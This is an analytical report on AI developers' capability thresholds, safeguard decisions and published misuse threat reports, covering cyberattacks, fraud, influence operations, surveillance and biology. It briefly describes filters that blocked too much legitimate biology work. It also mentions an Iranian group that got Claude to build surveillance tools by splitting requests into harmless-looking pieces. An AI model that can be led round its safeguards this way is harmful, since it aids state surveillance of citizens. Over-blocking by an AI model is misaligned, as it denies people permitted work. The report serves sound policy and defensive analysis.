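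### Thresholds and the burden of proof

A capability threshold's requirements are less clear when nobody knows whether a model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic said its rule applies when a model has reached the threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. In the second case, a lack of evidence is enough to require protections.

Anthropic acted on that kind of uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 that month. It applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 standard but said it had not determined whether the model needed it. The standard added filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters target extended help with a weapons project rather than single facts that anyone can look up. The company also used more than 100 security measures to protect the model from theft,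 including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store it.

Anthropic's trial of written attack plans contributed to its decision to activate the protections for Opus 4, but the trial did not show that people could have carried out those plans. The company also wanted experience with the protections before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic expected later models to come closer to the threshold, so it began preparing after the previous model, which did not require the protections. The decision therefore does not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous.

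A developer might have reason to add protections before knowing whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that protections cost $5 million while testing continues, and that a dangerous model without them would cause an expected $100 million of harm over the same period. If the protections prevent all of that harm, they are worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. While models fail a basic biology exam, the developer might put that chance at 1% and add no protections. Passing the exam doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, but once a model passes, the developer might raise the estimate to 15%. Protections are then worth their cost, even though the model is probably harmless.

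This is roughly what happened with biology benchmarks, which used to give clearly negative results. METR argues that researchers should spend less time proving today's systems safe and more time working out how to recognise dangerous ones. Otherwise, a developer who adds protections without being sure a model needs them cannot tell when to remove them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the protections on Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

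Decisions about protections can also depend on how much legitimate work they block. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It did so because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work, not because a test had shown the model to be less capable than feared. The company kept its restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of the requests it stopped blocking may have been harmless, so the 85% fall doesn't mean that the model became 85% more helpful to an attacker.

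### Restricting Mythos

Test evidence played a more direct part in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Outside tests largely supported Anthropic's claim about the model's ability to exploit software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

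A test can show that a model is good at exploiting flaws, but the decision to share it with defenders also depends on a judgement that they will repair flaws faster than attackers get similar tools. None of the published tests measured whether defenders would be faster.

In June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, went to the Glasswing organisations. Mythos 5 was slightly better at attacks than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic widened access even though the measured danger had risen. The safeguards had changed the decision, and whether it was a good one depends on how well they work, which a capability score doesn't measure.

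The arrangement continued in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

Mythos 5.2 was judged not to have reached Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which concerns helping well-resourced teams develop new weapons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. Uncertainty had been a reason to act in the case of Opus 4, but the public versions of both newer models already had biology safeguards, so they were protected even with a finding of "not reached".

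The judgement is still hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz accepted it, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic could answer by committing in advance to an interpretation of the results, as the forecasters in the Active Site survey did.

### Two companies, opposite decisions on persuasion

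In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and protecting its most capable models. It had rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion two months earlier, so the removal did not follow from a test that found little ability. The revised framework covers only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

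By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It said the addition built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people, but it did not publish its main test, a study with 10,101 participants, until 2026.

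One company dropped manipulation as a risk category and the other added it. They disagreed about whether the harm could be severe enough and which part of a company should handle it, and no published experiment explains their different decisions. Later experiments showed that chatbots can change political opinions and get people to sign petitions, but ethical limits kept the stakes too low to show whether manipulation causes harm on the scale that either framework is meant to cover.

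OpenAI's choice places more weight on catching misuse after a model's release. Its threat reports are the public part of that work.

### Who misuses AI, and for what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and weapons. OpenAI's reports focus on scams and covert political influence, and Google's focus on cyberattacks.

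**Cyberattacks.** The attackers in Anthropic's report include suspected state groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. A lone activist ran a campaign against several victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

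A wider set of cases gives some idea of what less remarkable attackers do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who used AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. By May, the group described use on an "industrial" scale. Google also reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the attack widely, but Google discovered it first, which may have prevented its wide use.

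**Fraud.** OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation, impersonation and conversations with victims. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to another Cambodian operation, which ran romance, investment and fake police scams. These were mostly organised groups that already ran scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found more generally that attackers were adding AI to existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

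**Political influence.** Most operators of influence campaigns are linked to governments, and most of their campaigns reach few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, whose posts got little or no response. OpenAI put them in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that a Russian campaign built around a supposed expert community in Israel also had relatively small audiences.

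The exception came in October 2026, when OpenAI put a Russian operation in Latin America in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, though they did produce some fake leaked documents with it. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of what the operation's fake research centre published, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

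Some of the information about the operation's success comes from those internal reports. People reporting their own achievements to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, so their claims need checking against what news outlets published.

**Surveillance and weapons.** Anthropic found people linked to Chinese, Iranian and Malian security services using Claude to monitor citizens or to build software to do so. The system built for Mali was designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group tested a guided rocket, apparently without success.

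The five biology cases involve working scientists, most of them linked to state institutions or state-funded projects, whose research could lead to medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In one case, its filters limited the researcher to older, weaker models, which helped mainly with clerical work and planning. In another, a newer model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic says the cases do not show that its models are about to enable a biological attack.

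### Do the tests and the records match?

| Misuse | What tests found | What threat reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Agents can finish long attacks on weakly defended networks | Many cases, with people directing agents |
| Fraud | AI writes cheap phishing emails and can win a stranger's trust | Many cases, with AI assisting human scammers |
| Political influence | Conversations change opinions, but most of the effect fades | Many campaigns, usually with small audiences |
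| Biological weapons | Large gains on paper, no significant gain for novices in the laboratory | No attack, but worrying research by trained scientists |
| Surveillance | Rarely among the misuses that developers test | Several government-linked systems |

Test results match recorded misuse most closely for cyberattacks, where both show AI carrying out much of the attack. Even so, the tests may understate what attackers can achieve. In a test, an agent working alone on a fixed network may get stuck, while a criminal can correct the agent or move on to an easier victim. The recorded attacks also include many on badly protected systems, where an agent's tendency to set off alarms matters less.

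In fraud, AI has done more in tests than in most recorded misuse. An AI system won people's trust by itself in a week-long experiment, but reports of misuse mostly describe AI translating and writing scripts for human staff. This fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about cheap labour. If AI becomes cheaper than that labour, today's records will be a poor guide to misuse over the next few years.

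Persuasion tests match recorded misuse least closely. The largest experiments measured conversations between a chatbot and one person, but the Russian operation that spread furthest relied on recruited researchers, forged documents and the news media. Analysts would have learned little about that operation from better scores on conversation. A test closer to the recorded cases might measure whether AI helps a small group get a false story past an editor.

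Most of the tests and rankings leave out surveillance, though it may affect millions of people. It is hard to test because there is often no single moment when it succeeds. The harm comes from what a government does with the information, and much of the software would be ordinary in another setting. One of the Iranian groups got Claude to build tools by asking for them in small, harmless-looking pieces.

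Recorded cases have already affected what Anthropic tests and blocks. Alongside the September report, it published new tests of how well models can find people from small pieces of information and design conventional weapons, and it introduced filters for explosives and weapons development. From its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, because a filter cannot reliably infer a researcher's intent from a technical question. The recorded cases include examples of what people ask for and how they disguise it, which capability tests lack.

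The record is much weaker evidence of uplift. Anthropic tries to estimate how much faster, wider or deeper an attack became because of AI, but it has no control group of similar attackers without AI. A group that robs ten companies with AI might have robbed eight without it, or none. Investigators could estimate uplift better by comparing a group's victims and speed before and after it adopted AI, although its targets and staff may have changed too.

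### Who gets caught, and who gets published

The public learns about a case of misuse only if somebody detects it and then publishes it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's means of identifying misuse as automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. These methods are more likely to catch people who state a harmful aim or reuse accounts that the company already knows. Anthropic says that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, and that more capable users can make their requests look legitimate.

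The company must then choose to publish the case. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Because detection favours careless users and publication favours unusual cases, the published record can lead readers to either underestimate or overestimate misuse.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters and 100 state spies misuse a system, and the company catches 30% of the fraudsters but only 2% of the spies. It detects 300 fraudsters and two spies, a ratio of 150 to 1 when the true ratio is 10 to 1. If it publishes two cases of each because those cases show something new, readers see equal numbers and can't work out the true ratio from them.

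The analysis of 832 banned accounts mostly avoids the second problem because it isn't limited to striking cases, but it still leaves out misusers the company didn't detect. Writing malware may also look so common partly because it is easier to detect than requests such as summarizing a company's public documents before an attack.

Counts from different companies can't be added together. OpenAI reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a network may contain one account or dozens. Banning an account also doesn't necessarily end an operation. The Malian surveillance system ran on local models, so closing the developer's account stopped further work with Claude but left the system running.

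Each developer also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages. One company might see only a translation request and another only a coding request, neither of which would look harmful. Google has a wider view because its security business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins regardless of which tools the attackers used. But Mandiant sees only the break-ins that victims ask it to investigate, and investigators must often infer AI use from traces.

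Companies also have interests in what they publish. OpenAI's June report concerned campaigns that criticised data centres and accused OpenAI of losing user data. OpenAI disclosed that the campaigns got little attention, but a company is likely to investigate attacks on itself closely. Shared case records that outside researchers could inspect would reduce this problem, as long as the records protected victims and ongoing investigations.

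### Missing models and missing catastrophes

The most capable models, which had the most alarming test results, are almost absent from the record of misuse. Only one of Anthropic's September cases involved Fable or Mythos, and in that case someone tried to copy a model's abilities. This may be because only selected organisations had access to Mythos, and Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended. Fable's safeguards may also have pushed people towards weaker models, as filters on earlier models had done in one of the biology cases, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

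For catastrophic misuse, even a complete record of misuse would provide little information about the risk for a long time. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people is a constant 0.3%, the chance of four years without one is 98.8%. If the yearly chance is 1.5%, it is still 94.1%. Four years without an attack are nearly as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate.

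Investigators can look for earlier signs, such as people trying to get dangerous materials or hiding the purpose of risky research. In one 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search can show that people with relevant skills want to use AI. Because it started with institutions that already worried the company, it can't measure how common these people are among all users, and it would have missed a lone attacker with no connection to those institutions.
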